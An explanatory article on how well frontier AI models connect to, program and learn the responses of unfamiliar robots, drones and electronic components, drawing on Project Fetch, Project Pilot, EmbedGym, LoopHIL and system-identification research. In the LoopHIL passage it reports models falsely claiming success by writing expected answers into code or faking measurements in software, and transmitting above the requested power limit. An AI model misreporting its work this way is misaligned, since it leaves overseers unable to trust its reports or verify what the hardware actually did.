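# How well frontier AI models can operate unfamiliar robots and build new ones

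## What it means to operate an unfamiliar robot

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers train them mainly on text, code and images rather than on data from robots, but researchers now connect them to robot dogs, drones, mechanical arms and humanoids and have them do physical work. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Project Fetch*, an account of how much Claude helped staff to program a robot dog. It predicted that a world where frontier models are "capable of successfully interacting with previously unknown pieces of hardware is coming soon".

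Anthropic based the prediction on software, where programmers first used models to debug fragments of code and later handed them whole tasks. It expected hardware to follow the same course. But it cautioned that timelines were unclear, because nobody knew how fast models would improve or how much slow trial and error in the physical world would hold them back. It also cautioned that controlling an existing machine is different from designing, building and improving a new one.

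Much depends on how one reads "interacting" and "unknown". Reading a robot's camera and keeping a humanoid on its feet are both interactions, but they are very different engineering problems. The robot in the experiment was a commercial product, new to the people in the room but familiar to many others. The company's wording was narrower seven months later, when Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) wrote in *Project Fetch*, a follow-up under the same title, that models seemed much closer to using "off-the-shelf physical tools with relative ease", at least for limited purposes.

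### From an instruction to a movement

A robot's body, or embodiment, is its particular shape, joints, motors and sensors. The Unitree Go2, the robot dog from Project Fetch, has 12 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. A robot has roughly as many degrees of freedom as powered joints, and the Go2 has three of these joints in each leg. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on several bodies, including an arm with 7 degrees of freedom and a humanoid with 29. Each added joint is one more quantity that must be set correctly at every moment while the robot carries out a request such as "bring me the ball".

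The request contains no numbers. Before the robot moves, a person or a program has to identify the ball and work out where "me" is. A robot dog without a gripper cannot pick up a beach ball, so "bring" has to be interpreted as "push". The resulting plan is to turn until the ball comes into view, walk round to its far side, nudge it towards the speaker, and stop. The plan also requires localization, a running estimate of the robot's position and heading. Without that estimate, the software may find the ball but be unable to determine which way to push it.

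Each step of the plan then becomes a velocity command, such as 0.4 metres per second forward with a slight turn to the left. This command doesn't specify how the legs should move, so it goes to a policy, a rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action and is usually a trained neural network. The policy that makes a robot dog walk is called a gait policy, and engineers commonly produce one by reinforcement learning. A simulated robot tries out movements, a numerical reward adds points for forward speed and subtracts them for falling over, and training makes the high-scoring movements more likely. The finished policy reads the joint angles and body tilt and outputs twelve joint targets, the angles that the joints should reach next.

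A joint target is still not a force. The motor controller computes a torque, or turning force, from the gap between the target and the measured angle, typically by a rule of this form:

torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

Engineers tune the constants Kp and Kd to the machine. Suppose a knee is 0.1 radians short of its target and Kp is 30 newton-metres per radian. The first term is then 3 newton-metres. If the knee is already swinging towards the target at 1 radian per second and Kd is 1, the second term subtracts 1 newton-metre, which helps keep the leg from overshooting.

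The leg never moves exactly as intended. A foot may slip, the floor may slope, or the ball may roll away. Sensors in the joints and body, a camera and a lidar (which measures distances with laser light) record what happened, and software adjusts the next command. This cycle of acting, measuring and correcting is called closed-loop control. In open-loop control, the software sends a whole sequence of commands without checking the results.

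A walking robot runs several nested feedback loops at different speeds. According to Berman and colleagues, controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 corrections a second, but the models they tested usually took seconds to produce one reply. A model can therefore check on the ball every few seconds, but a faster controller has to keep the robot upright. The slow outer loop is also difficult because, as Ilie and colleagues describe, whoever steers must notice that the ball has gone off course, work out how the last command led to the error, find the ball again and adjust the next push.

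On a robot arm the middle of the chain looks different. In the set-up of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, the model names a position and orientation for the gripper, and a solver finds joint angles that would put the gripper there, a calculation that roboticists call inverse kinematics. If the software cannot accept the target, the arm stays still and the model receives an error message. Otherwise the arm moves, and the model gets new camera images along with the distance between the position it asked for and the one the arm reached. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, use a similar loop, in which the model requests a shift Δp from the measured starting position:

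p(goal) = p(start) + Δp

The next command has to correct any remaining difference between p(goal) and the measured end position. Neither system's checks guarantee that the arm won't hit something on the way. Slow replies from the model do less harm with an arm bolted to a table than with a legged robot, which can fall over before the next command arrives.

### Where the model enters the chain

A frontier model can command the robot at almost any level of this chain, and the level it uses is its control interface. This level determines how much of the work the model does and how much other software does.

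| Control interface | What the model produces | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torques | A turning force for every joint, over and over | Only the motor electronics |
| Controller code | A program that computes joint commands from sensor readings | A computer that runs the program fast enough |
| A policy of its own | A reward, a training set-up and a network | A simulator and hours of computing |
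| Gripper targets | Positions and orientations for the hand of an arm | Inverse kinematics and path planning |
| Velocity commands | Speeds forward, sideways and in turning | A ready-made gait policy |
| Spoken-style instructions | A sentence such as "pick up the ball" | A trained policy that understands sentences |

Policies that accept instructions as sentences are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. Developers train VLAs on large collections of robot data. This training gives a VLA practised movements but ties it to the kinds of bodies, objects and rooms in its data. Using what a policy learned on some robots to control a different one is a problem in its own right, called cross-embodiment transfer. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) notes that frontier models, by contrast,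 "were not built specifically for robots".

For several years, engineers mostly had a language model plan and a trained policy or ready-made skill carry out the plan. The language model might pick from named skills, which *JustRUA* (2026) describes as common, or write code. Zhou and colleagues point out that such code sets the order of actions, while hand-written geometry routines supply the exact grasping point and pose. In 2026 several groups dropped the intermediate layer and let the model choose every motion target. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this role in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* and argue that the old line between planning and control is blurring.

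Zhang and colleagues say that a language model itself serves as the policy only if no other learned policy stands between the model and the robot, and nobody fine-tunes the model on robot data or on the task for the evaluation. They also withheld ready-made "pick" and "place" functions, since these would have solved part of the task outside the model. The two conditions still allow robot data in the model's original training, so "no robot training" in this literature usually means no extra robot training.

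When a general model and a trained policy work together, their joint score does not measure how much the general model contributed, as Zhou and colleagues note. The same problem arises with simpler machines, such as drones. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) explains that a drone's firmware, called a flight controller, commands the motors directly and keeps the aircraft level without input from a pilot. A model that tells such a drone to fly forward has therefore shown that it can steer, but not that it could keep a drone in the air.

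### Four senses of "unfamiliar"

A robot can be new to its user but well documented online, as in Project Fetch. None of the eight participants was a robotics expert, but the web offered several ways to connect to the robot and a great deal of information about it, some of it wrong. A frontier model has an advantage here because its training text probably included manuals, example code and forum threads about the same machine or a similar one. The task is to pick out the right instructions and write software that follows them.

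A robot can also be absent from the model's training data, but this is hard to establish for any real product because outsiders seldom know what the data included. Berman and colleagues therefore invented a machine that was in no model's training data. TwinFlipper is a simulated pinball table on which the model works the flippers to keep a ball in the air. The researchers avoided classic control exercises, such as balancing a pendulum, because these appear so often in training text that a model may simply reproduce a known solution. TwinFlipper is much simpler than an unfamiliar robot with legs, though.

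Researchers often describe such tests as zero-shot, meaning that the model attempts something without training examples of it. The term is of little use unless they also say whether the task, the place or the robot body is new. For example, a VLA can work zero-shot in an unfamiliar kitchen while controlling the same arm that was used to collect its training data. A model may also be able to read about a robot that was absent from its training data. Any current model could read the manual for a robot that goes on sale next month.

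An undocumented robot has no manual, or its manual omits what matters. Anthropic met this problem while developing its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for connecting AI agents to laboratory and factory equipment, which it released as a research preview on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic wants the standard to help agents use devices they have never seen before, but an agent cannot always work out facts such as a robot arm's weight from the device's code. People have kept such facts in paper manuals, on their own computers or in their heads. Under the standard, users write these facts down in ordinary language, or an agent interviews them. The software then generates a reference file covering what the device can measure, what an operator can adjust and which safety limits apply.

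An agent that succeeds this way has operated a machine that was new to it, using documentation that someone had just supplied. Without that file, it would have to use system identification, which means sending test commands, measuring what happens and working out from the results how the machine responds. Even this requires a way to send commands, and the standard does not yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface.

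Finally, the robot may no longer match its manual because a technician has fitted a heavier gripper, a gearbox has worn or a leg has bent. The model must first detect the mismatch. In a similar exercise in Berman and colleagues, a simulated robot dog patrols four waypoints while the test software silently corrupts the model's commands. The error builds up, and the model has to detect it and compensate. However, the dog's legs stay undamaged and its gait policy keeps working as designed, which couldn't be relied on if a leg were bent.

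Success with a documented robot is some evidence, though thin, that a model can handle the other three cases. Robots share types of motor, communication protocols and programming conventions, and a model that gets through one badly explained interface has shown debugging skill that should carry over to the next. But the other cases require different kinds of work. With good documentation, a model can rely mostly on recall and search. With an undocumented machine, it has to experiment, which involves choosing a test command that will not break anything, telling one cause from another, and knowing when to stop. On an altered machine, recall can do harm, because a model that relies on the published figures will send commands suited to the robot before it was altered. The November 2025 prediction did not specify which kind of unknown hardware it covered, and the experiment behind it involved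 only a documented robot.

### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

A video of a robot fetching a ball proves that the robot can do it, but is a poor guide to how often it succeeds. If a robot succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A robot that fails four times out of five has an 89% chance of producing at least one good video in ten tries. Adding steps to a task lowers the chance of success. If a task has five independent steps and each is 90% reliable, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

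Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a study of AI models flying an indoor drone, separately measures whether a model reaches a reference level in at least one of ten simulated runs and whether it does so on average. A team of people and coding agents had set the reference level. It also matters who judges success. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues use the simulator to determine whether the model succeeded and disregard the model's own statement that it has finished.

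### The stages

Operating a robot begins with connecting to it to read its sensors and send it commands. The operator then learns how the robot responds, controls its joints, tracks its position and uses any policy already trained for it. Designing a new robot is a further stage, and building, testing and improving that robot is another. Ilie and colleagues left the most advanced stages to future research, including whether models can write control policies for particular tasks or design robotic systems themselves.

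## Connecting to a robot and writing its first programs

Before a frontier model can use a robot, the two must be able to exchange data. The model sets this up as a coding agent, running inside software such as Anthropic's Claude Code that lets it edit files, run commands on a computer and read the output. With a new commercial robot, the agent has to connect to it, read its sensors, make it move a little, and fix its own code when something fails. These tasks take no skill at moving legs or arms, but capable people can still fail at them. In the first Project Fetch experiment, a team of four Anthropic staff worked until lunch without getting a connection.

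### From a cable to a first step

A commercial robot may accept connections in several ways, such as through a network socket, a Wi-Fi link or a phone app, and these do not always give access to the same functions. The agent can list the laptop's network connections and check which addresses respond. It then needs a software library that handles the robot's message format. This may be the manufacturer's software development kit (SDK), an unofficial library written by users, or ROS 2, an open-source framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages over named channels.

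In *OpenRUA* (2026), researchers gave an off-the-shelf coding agent little more than a terminal on the robot's computer, the ROS 2 documentation and a few example tools. A "read me" file directed the agent to a configuration file listing the robot's sensors, control interfaces and joints. The agent then read observations as files and moved the robot by writing programs, much as it would explore an unfamiliar software project.

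To use a sensor, a program has to interpret the data it receives. A camera typically sends compressed frames that the program has to decode. A lidar sends a point cloud, a list of three-dimensional coordinates where its laser hit a surface. The program can receive either kind of data without errors and still misinterpret it, for instance by swapping left and right. The agent can catch such mistakes by opening a saved image, or by placing the robot a known distance from a wall and comparing that distance with the lidar's reading.

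The first movement is usually a velocity command to the robot's existing gait policy. It should use a low speed for a short time to limit how far the robot travels, and the program should send a stop command even if it crashes halfway. The agent then compares the robot's actual movement with the movement it commanded. In *WetRobo* (2026), a kit for biology laboratories, a coding agent that controls an arm checks camera images, joint angles and the gripper opening directly, and can write small programs to measure alignment and progress. The agent took the cap off a reagent bottle this way without consulting the human demonstrations that came with the kit.

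Several groups have tried this approach on robot arms, but their agents did not all get the same information, so the results need careful reading. According to the survey in *Embodied First Exam* (2026), one system, FAEA, ran an unmodified Claude agent on simulated tasks with access to the simulator's internal state, which no real robot provides. Another, Agent as Policy, had a general-purpose agent interpret camera images and send motion commands on real robots.

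Conflicting documentation makes the early steps hard because most mistakes produce the same symptom (no data arrives). Suppose a connection needs the right link, network address, library and library version, with three candidates for each. Of the 81 possible combinations, perhaps one works, and the rest fail in much the same way. Someone who can test each choice separately, for example by checking that the robot responds on the network before installing any library, needs at most 12 tests. False claims online are particularly damaging because a reader who wrongly believes that the working method does not apply to this robot will rule it out and search the remaining combinations in vain.

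### Project Fetch with human teams

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four and gave each team a Unitree Go2. Both teams could use the internet, but only one could use Claude. They had one day to complete eight tasks. The first was to fetch a beach ball using the manufacturer's handheld controller, mainly to get a feel for the robot. They then had to connect a computer to the robot, read data from its camera and lidar, write their own program for driving it, and use that program to bring back the ball. The remaining tasks were to track the robot's position, detect the ball in software, and have the robot fetch the ball without anyone steering.

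The team with Claude completed seven tasks and the other team six. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The team without Claude rejected the easiest way to connect because they believed a false claim online, and the organisers gave them a hint after watching them struggle for a long time. Once the team had the camera working, they moved on but left one person working on the lidar, who succeeded only near the end of the day.

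After connecting, the team without Claude finished its driving program sooner, though its operator had to work from occasional still images while the other team's program showed live video. The team without Claude was also quicker at localization. The team with Claude had nearly solved that problem in about the same time, but its plot had the coordinates flipped. It switched to a member's quite different method, failed with it, and then returned to fix the original bug. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code as the other team, some of it for side projects such as a controller that accepted plain-language commands. Members of both teams guessed that the people without Claude would do better in a quiz on the software library.

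The team with Claude also nearly caused an accident. It told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. The program ran as written, so no error message could have warned the team. To catch the mistake, the team would have had to measure the room or program the robot to stop when its lidar detected something close ahead. The ball detector had a similar flaw. The team had trained it to recognise green balls, and it worked until somebody put the ball on green artificial grass.

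### Project Fetch with the model alone

Before the August experiment, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks without people. It could not, and like the team without Claude, it got stuck on how to connect. Anthropic repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, without the two tasks that needed a person at the controls, and published the results in June 2026. In three separate trials, a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the opening prompt, approved the model's commands and allowed it to go on to each new task, and the model did everything else.

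| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone (average of three trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four plus ball detection | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

The model quickly picked the best of the competing ways to reach the sensors, and much of its code worked on the first try. Ball detection took the team with Claude 83 minutes and the model about two and a half minutes (both calculated by subtraction), even though the model defaulted to an outdated detection algorithm and had to work around it. That choice probably explains why one of the three detection trials took much longer than the others.

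Opus 4.7 failed at the last task in nearly the same way as the people had. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but it controlled the pushes poorly and never got it all the way back. People who steered by hand managed this after some practice. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers later wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot was capable of the task. Anthropic thought it very likely that its current models could do the same with more time and more supporting software.

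### What the nine minutes measure

The speed-up is very large, and no plausible correction would eliminate it. But its size does not establish how far the result applies to unfamiliar hardware in general.

The "37 times faster" figure compares the model with novices. Someone who had connected to a Go2 before would have skipped the dead ends that used up the first team's morning, so the figure does not measure the model's advantage over a working roboticist. The volunteers also used Claude every day at work. Anthropic acknowledged that taking it away probably disoriented them and that the gap between the teams would have been smaller with people less used to AI. The organisers' hint, however, narrowed the gap by shortening the slower team's time.

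The eight people were randomly assigned to only two teams, so one unusually good or distracted member could have changed a team's result. The model had only three trials, and a model with a 37% chance of completing a task would complete it three times in a row about once in twenty sets of trials. However, the completion times varied little, which suggests that the model was following a reliable method rather than getting lucky. Anthropic did not report whether the researcher refused any of the commands that needed approval, so it is hard to know how much that supervision helped.

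The biggest limitation of Project Fetch is its choice of robot. The Go2 was well documented online, which helped the model. It also came with a gait policy, so the model never had to control the motors, which is far harder for current models. The study therefore tested whether a model could find and apply existing knowledge about a robot that could already walk.

Anthropic partly answered this objection. It said it had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and it attributed the gains to "much more general scaling". Special training on robot dogs might have helped with robot dogs and little else, whereas a general gain in coding and debugging should carry over to other devices. But general scaling can also improve a model's recall of manuals and forum posts, and because Anthropic used the same type of robot both times, the experiment cannot separate better recall from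 better debugging. A cleaner test would use a robot released after the model's training ended.

Anthropic has since released stronger models but appears not to have published a rerun with them. The nearest thing to a follow-up is a July 2026 study by Berman and colleagues, in which several models steered a physical Go2. No model completed one loop of an office corridor using the camera alone. The robot was already connected in that test, and the models had difficulty seeing and remembering where it was.

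### Writing drivers and firmware

Some of the missing evidence comes from writing drivers and firmware. A driver is a program that turns a request such as "read the temperature" into the exact signals that a device accepts. Firmware is the software that runs on a device's own small processor, or microcontroller. Engineers write both using datasheets, the manufacturers' documents that list a component's electrical limits, internal settings and timing rules. An agent doing this work may have to produce the layer of software that the Go2's manufacturer had already supplied.

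Connecting to a robot is easier when the task is to add an arm to an existing system. In *RIO* (2026), researchers gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, their robot-control framework and the SDK for an AgileX PiPER arm, which the framework did not yet support. The agent wrote 420 lines across three files in 9.2 minutes, with no human intervention. Wiring and mounting the arm took people about 40 minutes. The researchers then checked the result by steering the arm remotely through a cup-stacking task.

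In *DS2Agent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash write drivers for ten components on a common development board, including an accelerometer, a clock and a current monitor. With only the datasheet and the board's SDK, the agent took about 12 minutes per component on average. With ready-made drivers that a separate system had prepared from the datasheets, it took 25 seconds, but this excludes the time spent preparing them, so the comparison favors the ready-made drivers. In both cases, timing stopped as soon as the code compiled, or was translated into machine instructions without errors, so the times don't show whether the drivers worked.

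Three small applications were a better test. The agent had to switch on a fan when a sensor got warm, level a tilting platform with a motor, and disconnect an electrical load when the current rose too high. It passed the functional checks on all three with or without the prepared material, though the material saved time.

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, shows more clearly how often programs that compile still fail to work. It tested eight models on 598 tasks involving 41 kinds of component, using simulated circuits that run the same firmware file an engineer would load onto a physical board. When the models received only compiler errors as feedback, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed when they ran. For some combinations of model and board, the failure rate reached 73%.

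One failure shows why. The task was to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light every second and report both readings. The agent set one control bit wrongly, so the sensor stayed in ordinary mode and the ultraviolet reading was always zero. The code compiled and ran, and the zeros in the log looked reasonable because a sensor indoors receives hardly any ultraviolet light. The agent found the bug only when it could set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and see that the reading stayed at zero.

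The same pattern held across the benchmark. Letting the models run their code and read its log raised the pass rate by only 0.9 percentage points, because they fixed 7.1% of the tasks but broke another 6.1% that had been working. Letting them change sensor inputs and press virtual buttons raised the overall pass rate to 89.1%, from roughly 80% with compiler feedback alone. Under these conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model shown, passed 95% to 100% of tasks on every type of board. Zhao and colleagues also graded a sample of the programs on physical boards, and the results matched the simulator's 98.3% of the time, so the simulator is a good stand-in.

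These components were documented, though, and the agents could search for and install existing driver libraries. Zhao and colleagues relied on such libraries to build the simulator, because datasheets often leave start-up sequences and default settings ambiguous, and similar modules from different sellers vary in their wiring and addresses. Even a part that costs a few dollars can therefore have conflicting documentation. Working code settles the conflict because somebody has already tried it on the hardware.

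### When the agent has real instruments

Radio links are harder, since two devices can each seem to work and still fail to communicate. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four tasks with real radio equipment. The simplest was to transmit a plain signal. In the hardest, a low-power tag had to send data to a commercial receiver by reflecting another transmitter's signal, and the receiver had to accept the packets. A timing error of half a percent in the tag's code makes the receiver reject every packet without any warning.

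With ordinary coding tools and the hardware attached, the models completed 13 of 24 runs. The researchers then provided tested software tools for the equipment, expert notes, instrument measurements and checks that indicated which device was at fault. With this help, the models completed 19 of 24 runs, and completions of the hardest task rose from one of six to five of six. Each model attempted each task only once in each condition, so the scores of individual models mean little, but Claude Opus 5.5 completed all four tasks even without the extra help.

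Without the researchers' extra tools, models transmitted at up to 19 decibels above the requested power on the simplest task, about 80 times too strong. The tools enforced the limit in code, and no run with them exceeded it. Code could enforce a robot's speed limit in the same way, without relying on anyone to calculate a safe speed from the distance to the table.

Models also sometimes reported success falsely. In seven of the 24 runs without the extra tools, a model claimed success that the hardware did not support, for example by writing the expected answer into its program or generating the "measurement" in software. With the tools, there were still four such claims. All eleven came from the two smallest models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Using a stronger model reduces the problem on these tasks, but someone who gives an agent a new robot still needs a way to check the work independently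 of the agent.

Adding goals can also break a working link. When Shah and colleagues asked the models to also reduce the tag's power consumption on the hardest task, completions with the full set of tools fell from five of six to one of six. The extra work used up time, and each change could push the tag's timing outside the receiver's tolerance.

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard is meant to spare agents much of this low-level work. It gives every device a driver with the same basic commands, such as "read" and "write". Anthropic reported that this cuts the time needed to integrate laboratory equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera where the beam had moved, and tried again. It then used what it had learned to write a fixed script that aligns the laser without further input from the model. But a standard interface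 does not help a model interpret a physical fault. At the biotechnology company Genentech, foaming protein samples caused errors, and researchers had to guide Claude to see that the cause was the foam and not a software bug.

### Software for flying a drone

With drones, much of this work moved from people to models within about a year. In *Robot builds a robot’s brain*, from August 2025, the engineer Peter Burke had AI models write a complete control station for a small drone. The station runs on a computer aboard the drone and serves a web page with a map and buttons for taking off, landing and flying to a chosen point. Burke wrote none of the roughly 10,000 lines of code, but the project still took about 100 hours of human time, much of it spent waiting for replies.

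Burke spent the hours directing the models and testing their code. Burke began with Claude in a web browser, ran into the limit on conversation length, and moved to Gemini 2.5 and then to two programming environments with AI built in. Burke asked for one feature at a time, tried the result on a bench, and pasted error messages back into the chat. Models repeatedly got the syntax wrong when one file had to generate another. Changes that affected several parts of the program were the hardest, because no model could process all of the code at once. On one test flight the drone's position did not update on the map, and on another the drone did not respond to the take-off command. Burke flew over an empty field and kept a manual remote control in reserve, but did not need it on the final flights.

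Burke estimated that students had spent about 2,000 hours on a very similar system, which suggests a twentyfold reduction in hours. The estimate is rough because it assumes every student worked a standard number of hours. Burke had also supervised the earlier project and knew what to ask for.

Project Pilot removed most of that human direction. Andon Labs, which ran the tests with Anthropic, asked 15 models to write software for an indoor drone to find and follow a particular person. The task consisted of building a map from video, locating the drone on it, navigating between rooms, detecting the person and following them. Newer models got steadily further. In its best runs, the top model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the reference software on every part except building the map.

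Fable 5 also ran tests of its own work that Burke had had to run by hand. In one run it worked out the tilt of the drone's camera to within four degrees from the grout lines between floor tiles. In another it built a rough simulation of the environment and used it to catch bugs before submitting its code.

On a real drone, Fable 5's software followed a person more closely than the reference software did. But it could not fly the drone from room to room, because errors in its map carried over into later steps. At one point it flew the drone at a wall that it had misidentified as a doorway. Models also took longer to perform consistently than to succeed once. Fable 5's average over ten simulated runs reached the reference level on three of the five tasks, about six months after a model first exceeded that level in a single run.

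## Learning how an undocumented machine responds

The robots and components in these experiments came with manuals, datasheets or software libraries. On a machine without documentation, an operator may get a command through and still not know what it will do. Engineers find out by system identification, in which they fit equations to the machine's recorded responses to test commands. If they measure the machine at regular intervals, the equations have this form:

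x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The state x(t) describes the machine at step t, for example by its position, heading and speed. The command is u(t), and the rule f gives the next state. This rule, called the response model, is a set of equations, not an AI model, though an AI model may find it.

Engineers usually start by choosing a form for f with a few unknown parameters. They then find the parameter values that minimise the total squared difference between predicted and measured states, and check the result on recordings not used in the fit. A program can use a good response model in reverse to find the command that leads to a desired state. When the predictions become inaccurate, the engineers collect new data and fit the model again.

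### A robot with unknown wiring

Suppose a small robot has two driven wheels and accepts two numbers, u1 and u2, but nobody knows which number drives which wheel. An overhead camera measures its motion. The command (1, 0) makes it move forward at 0.1 metres per second while turning at −0.5 radians per second. The command (0, 1) gives the same forward speed and a turning rate of +0.5. If the effects simply add up, then:

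forward speed = 0.1 × u1 + 0.1 × u2

turning rate = −0.5 × u1 + 0.5 × u2

The four coefficients form the response matrix, with one column for each command channel:

```
R = [  0.1   0.1 ]
    [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

To travel straight at 0.2 metres per second, the robot needs a turning rate of zero, so u1 must equal u2. The forward speed is then 0.2 × u1, so the command is (1, 1). For any forward speed v and turning rate w, the command is u1 = 5v − w and u2 = 5v + w.

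The two tests also show which input drives which wheel. If a positive rate means a left turn, u1 on its own turns the robot right, so it must drive the left wheel. A robot that pivots around a stationary wheel advances at half the speed of the moving wheel, so the left wheel was running at 0.2 metres per second. Dividing that speed by the turning rate of 0.5 radians per second gives the distance between the wheels, 0.4 metres.

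Neither test ran both wheels at once, so the straight path is a prediction. Suppose the robot moves at 0.19 metres per second and turns right at 0.05 radians per second. It needs 0.01 metres per second more forward speed and 0.05 radians per second more left turn. Putting these values into the formulas gives a correction of (0, 0.1), so the next command is (1, 1.1). If the robot needs the same correction every time, the right wheel is weaker than the first tests suggested, and its column of the matrix should change.

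Some wiring faults can't be fixed this way. If both numbers drove the same wheel, the two columns would point in the same direction, and no command would make the robot drive straight.

### Delay, slip and unsafe tests

A delay can make a correct procedure produce a wrong matrix. Suppose each test lasts one second and the robot reacts one second late. It stands still during (1, 0), then turns right during (0, 1). The operator wrongly concludes that u1 does nothing and u2 drives the left wheel. The operator can avoid this error by holding each command until the motion settles, or by including earlier commands in the state.

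Even a short delay in a robot's response matters when predicting its movement. In *ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026), an AI agent fitted response models to recordings from real machines, including a two-wheeled TurtleBot 2. The robot's heading responded about 0.2 seconds, or one sample, late. The commands changed every five samples, and the first samples after these changes accounted for 83% of the squared error in predicting the next heading.

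When a robot's wheels slip, its movement no longer matches what its motors do. On a wet floor, the command (1, 1) may turn both wheels at exactly the expected speed while the robot hardly moves. Readings from sensors in the wheels would then match the false prediction, and only an outside reference, such as a camera or a wall at a known distance, would reveal the error. The TurtleBot's recorded position came from its own on-board estimate, so the test scores would not reflect any slip that the estimate missed. Slip also varies with the floor, speed and load, so a matrix measured on carpet may be wrong on tiles.

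The tests can also damage the robot. A full-strength command can drive it off a table or swing an arm into its own base. Small commands are safer, but their effects are harder to measure. Suppose the speed measurements have a random error of 0.05 metres per second, and a full-strength command on one wheel changes the speed by 0.1 metres per second. Averaging 25 repeats reduces the error to 0.01, a tenth of the change. At a tenth of the strength, the same relative accuracy takes 2,500 repeats. Friction may also prevent a weak command from moving the robot at all, leaving the operator thinking that the channel is dead.

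### Choosing the most informative test

Choosing tests carefully reduces the number needed. Suppose the two-wheeled robot's wires are either straight or crossed. The command (1, 1) sends it straight ahead in both cases, so the result doesn't show which wiring it has. The command (1, 0) turns it one way if the wires are straight and the other way if they are crossed, so one short test is enough to identify the wiring.

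*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) applied this principle to a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Its software started with no description of how the parts of the body were connected. After one random movement, it generated 15 candidate self-models, simulated bodies that might explain the tilt sensor readings. It then searched for the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, had the robot perform it, and revised the candidates to fit the new data. After 16 movements, it used the best candidate to work out a gait in simulation.

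The researchers ran 30 experiments with this method and 30 with each of two alternatives that made 16 random movements, using about the same amount of computing for all three. Choosing the movements by disagreement found the correct body layout more often and gave more accurate self-models. The gaits carried the real robot forward, though the distances differed somewhat from the predictions, probably because of friction and because some symmetrical postures could tip either way. After the robot lost the lower part of one leg, it resumed testing, inferred that the leg was shorter and found a new way to walk.

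Bongard told Scientific American that a damaged robot needs to recover using few trial movements. Earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands, and a planetary rover that tried that many could damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

The robot had considerable help. Its software included a simulator and the information that the body had eight limbs in a flat arrangement, and its joint sensors worked. After the damage, the software kept the layout it had already inferred and changed only the sizes of the limbs, so it could recognise a shortened leg but not one reattached in a different place. The researchers also based the gaits on the most successful of their 30 experiments. They chose it by how closely the robot's candidates agreed, which the robot itself could compute, but agreement was only a moderate guide to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.425).

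### Learning a body from video

The response matrix in the two-wheeled example is a simple Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each command changes slightly. A soft rubber hand is harder to describe because it bends everywhere and has no fixed set of joint angles to use as outputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, an early version of a paper that appeared in Nature in 2025, avoided choosing outputs at all. They trained a neural network to look at a camera image and estimate a separate Jacobian for every point on the robot:

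δx = J(x, image) × δu

Here δu is a small change in the command and δx is the resulting movement of the point x. To collect training data, the researchers had each robot carry out random commands for two to three hours in front of 12 cameras. By learning to predict the motion in the videos, the network also learned which command channel moved which part, without anyone labelling the parts. After training, controlling the robot required only one camera. A program compared the positions of points on the robot with their target positions and solved for a suitable command about 12 times a second.

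The method worked on four very different machines: a $300 air-powered soft hand, a flexible wrist-like platform, a commercial hand with 16 degrees of freedom, and a $270 educational arm with a lot of play in its joints. On the commercial hand, the errors were under 3 degrees per joint and under 4 millimetres at each fingertip. When the researchers attached 350 grams of weights to the flexible platform, which made it tilt visibly, the controller still came within about 7 millimetres of its target without retraining. They say the approach replaces about a month of expert modelling.

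However, someone still has to choose a safe range for every command channel before the random commands begin. People also supplied the target movements by operating the robots by hand in front of a camera. Because the researchers let each robot come to rest before taking the next picture, the network learned where parts end up but not how they swing on the way there. That is adequate for a robotic hand closing slowly, but not for a running robot. Li and colleagues also point out that an outside camera may not show whether a legged robot's foot is touching the ground. This matters because the same motor command lifts the foot when it is in the air but pushes the whole body when it is on the ground.

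### Policies that adapt while walking

A legged robot can't learn how its body responds by trying random commands for hours, because most of them would make it fall. The robotics company Skild AI instead did nearly all of the learning in simulation. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one policy on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them with wheels. The robots' masses, joint limits and motor strengths varied so widely that no single gait would work for all of them. To score well, the policy had to infer from recent experience what sort of body it was controlling.

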